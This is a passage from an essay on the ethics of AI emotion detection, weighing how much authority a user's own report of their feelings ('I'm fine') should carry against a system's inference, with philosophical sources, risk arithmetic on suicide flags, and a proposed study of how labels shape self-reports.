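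More seriously, the distribution describes how readers interpret a message, not how its writer feels. If every reader took Hannah's sarcastic thanks as sincere, the irreducible uncertainty would be zero, and Inoshita allows a measuring system limited authority when that uncertainty is negligible. Readers could also split evenly over a message whose writer knows exactly how they feel. Writers and readers often disagree in practice, so disagreement among readers is a poor guide to when the user should have the last word.

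Kim objects for a different reason in *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, a reply to Inoshita, arguing that a person's standing shouldn't shrink when measured ambiguity is small. Highly reliable prediction might justify a warning, but it wouldn't entitle the system to decide what someone's emotion means. Even *The rise of super-emotional intelligence*, which considers how machines might outdo expert human readers, attributes their possible advantage to continuous evidence, not privileged access to emotions.

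### How well people know their own minds

The fourth premise assumes that people have special access to their own emotions. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how far this access goes.

Donald Davidson's *First Person Authority* (1984) explains why listeners presume that sincere speakers know their own thoughts. A listener has to interpret a speaker's words and may get them wrong. Speakers usually can't misinterpret their own words, because what those words mean depends on how they use them. This justifies presuming that speakers are right about themselves, though they can still be mistaken. The argument works better for beliefs than for moods, since a user can know what "I'm not angry" means and still be angry.

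Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the classic evidence that people misreport their own minds. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent preferred the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. The shoppers were wrong about why they chose, but Nisbett and Wilson still thought people know their current emotions better than observers do. Their evidence therefore casts more doubt on a user's explanation of an emotion, such as "I'm angry because your code failed", than on the simple report "I'm angry".

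Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) extends the doubt to current feelings. In one example, Schwitzgebel's wife says he seems angry about doing the dishes. He sincerely looks for the anger, doesn't find it and denies it. He is wrong, because his wife can judge his mood from his face better than he can by introspection.

This is a real difficulty for Inoshita, who leaves open how to assign authority when several people share the context. It is a much weaker objection to giving a chatbot's user the last word. A spouse can see the person's face and draw on years of shared history, whereas a text assistant may have only one curt message. Even if people can misread their own emotions, it doesn't follow that the assistant reads them any better.

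Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) offers a reason to listen to users that doesn't depend on their being right. Fricker defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about their identity. In one of her examples, from the film of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge rightly suspects Ripley of murder, but her fiancé's father dismisses the suspicion as female intuition. Fricker also discusses people who are never asked because of prejudice. Kim's job candidate may be a similar case, if the software penalised a restraint common in her culture and nobody thought to ask her about it.

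Testimonial injustice requires prejudice, so an assistant that mistakes haste for anger equally often in all its users makes an error but doesn't commit that injustice. Fricker's account supports hearing people out and believing them as far as the evidence warrants, but it doesn't support always giving them the last word.

### When "I'm fine" is false

The hardest case for affective sovereignty is a user who says "I'm fine" but is mistaken or hiding a danger. Kim replies that people can have the standing to decide without being infallible. Voters are entitled to choose a government even if they are wrong about the economy, and people are likewise entitled to interpret their own feelings even if they sometimes get them wrong. *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap* distinguishes this standing from authority in a narrower sense, the power to make an interpretation determine what happens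 next.

The reply easily handles some emergencies. If a user says they feel great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the system can accept their account of how they feel and still treat the dose as dangerous.

Suicidal intent is harder because the danger depends partly on what is in the user's mind. Suppose that 12 per cent of flagged users are at risk, as in the example with OpenAI's 1.2 billion users. Suppose also that when the system asks, half of those at risk answer "I'm fine", and so do 90 per cent of the others. The chance that someone who gives this answer is at risk is

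(0.12 × 0.5) / (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.9) = 0.07.

An answer of "I'm fine" lowers the estimated risk from 12 per cent to 7. It is useful evidence, but a system that treated it as final would drop half of the people it had correctly flagged. Before the answer, sending a crisis message would be justified if the benefit of a needed message were at least 7.4 times the harm of an unneeded one. After it, the benefit would have to be at least about 13 times the harm, which is still a fairly low threshold.

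Kim allows reliable predictions to justify inquiry, warnings and "limited action", so an assistant can accept the user's account and still show a helpline number without violating affective sovereignty. Alerting a relative is much harder to reconcile with the principle, because it means acting on a reading the user has rejected. Kim doesn't say how reliable a prediction must be or who decides.

Consent in advance can help, as with ChatGPT's trusted contacts, and Kim's contract could record similar choices. But a company that alerts a relative without such consent has overruled the user for their own safety. That may be justified, but even with Kim's distinction, it is an exception to giving the user the last word.

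A system may reasonably give "I'm fine" limited weight if many people at risk say it. But if it gave the same words less weight from anyone who had mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, without evidence that their denials were less reliable, it would show the kind of prejudice Fricker describes.

### When a label changes the answer

Once a system has told a user they are anxious, the user's later agreement is not independent evidence that the detector was right, even if the user has the last word.

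The philosopher Ian Hacking called a broader version of this problem the looping effect. In *Kinds of People* (2007), he argues that classifying people can change them, so the classification may then have to change too. In one of his examples, patients diagnosed with multiple personality learned how people with it were supposed to behave, and the typical symptoms changed over time. Hacking was writing about whole categories of people over many years, but a chatbot's label can affect someone within a single conversation.

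Kim's *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* distinguishes four things that an inference can alter: the feeling, the person's understanding of it, how they express it, and how institutions treat them. If the person later agrees with the inference, it could be because of any of these changes or because the inference was correct.

Suppose a system tells 1,000 people that they are anxious, and 600 of them are. If a quarter of the other 400 come to accept the label, 700 people will agree with it when asked later. The system will appear to be 70 per cent accurate, although only 60 per cent of its labels were correct. Helpful advice can make the system appear less accurate, as with responses to suicide flags. If the advice calmed 300 of the anxious people and nobody wrongly accepted the label, only 300 people would still report anxiety, and the system would appear to be 30 per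 cent accurate.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to labels in these ways. In a survey of 188 people in *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), many expected automatic emotion tracking to give objective measurements, which would be a reason to defer to it. In *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatch users, people trusted themselves when they were sure how they felt, but readings that suggested they were worse off sometimes worried them. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) showed people an emotion analysis of their own messages. Four participants said the analysis didn't match what they felt, and the researchers suggest that the feedback may have led participants to state their emotions more directly. That would make later messages easier to classify, so the detector would seem to improve even though it hadn't changed.

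The simplest precaution is to record how people feel before showing them anything. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), participants wrote a personal narrative and reported their emotions, then read an AI's reframing of the narrative and reported their emotions again. The reframing can't have influenced the first report. But a change between the two reports could have other causes, so measuring the effect of a label also requires comparison groups.

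Kim recommends separating the steps of making an inference, showing it to the person, and acting on it. A study could do this by randomly assigning people to five groups and asking everyone at the end how they feel.

| Group | Reports feelings first? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden label | Yes | The system infers an emotion but doesn't show or use it |
| Shown label | Yes | The person sees the system's label |
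| Random label | Yes | The person sees a label chosen at random |
| No first report | No | The person sees the system's label |
| Used label | Yes | The system adapts its replies without showing the label |

Researchers would measure accuracy by comparing the system's labels with the first reports, using self-report as the criterion. They would then compare the final reports of the "shown label" and "hidden label" groups to see how being told the label affects what people report. The random labels carry no information about anyone, so if people's reports moved towards them, the cause would have to be suggestion. For ethical reasons, researchers should use only mild labels such as "bored", explain the deception afterwards and leave out anyone in crisis.

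The design includes a group without a first report because answering first may protect people from suggestion. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with trainee teachers in China, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in a series of classroom scenarios. When the AI's advice was misleading, those who recorded their own judgment first copied it completely 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with 46.8 per cent for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the order made no significant difference, though the study was too small to rule one out. People may hold a judgment about their own mood more or less firmly than one about a classroom. If the effect carries over, a study in which everyone reports first would underestimate how much labels influence ordinary users, who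 usually see the label without reporting first.

A mood-tracking app could use the same order every day, asking for the user's own word before displaying its label. The company would get a cleaner record, and users might be less easily swayed by the label. The record would still become less independent as users picked up the app's vocabulary. The company would therefore also need to check for the gradual narrowing that Kim warns about in *Interpretive Authority*, where repeated conversations leave a user with fewer ways to interpret what they feel. It could compare how long-term users and new users describe their moods.
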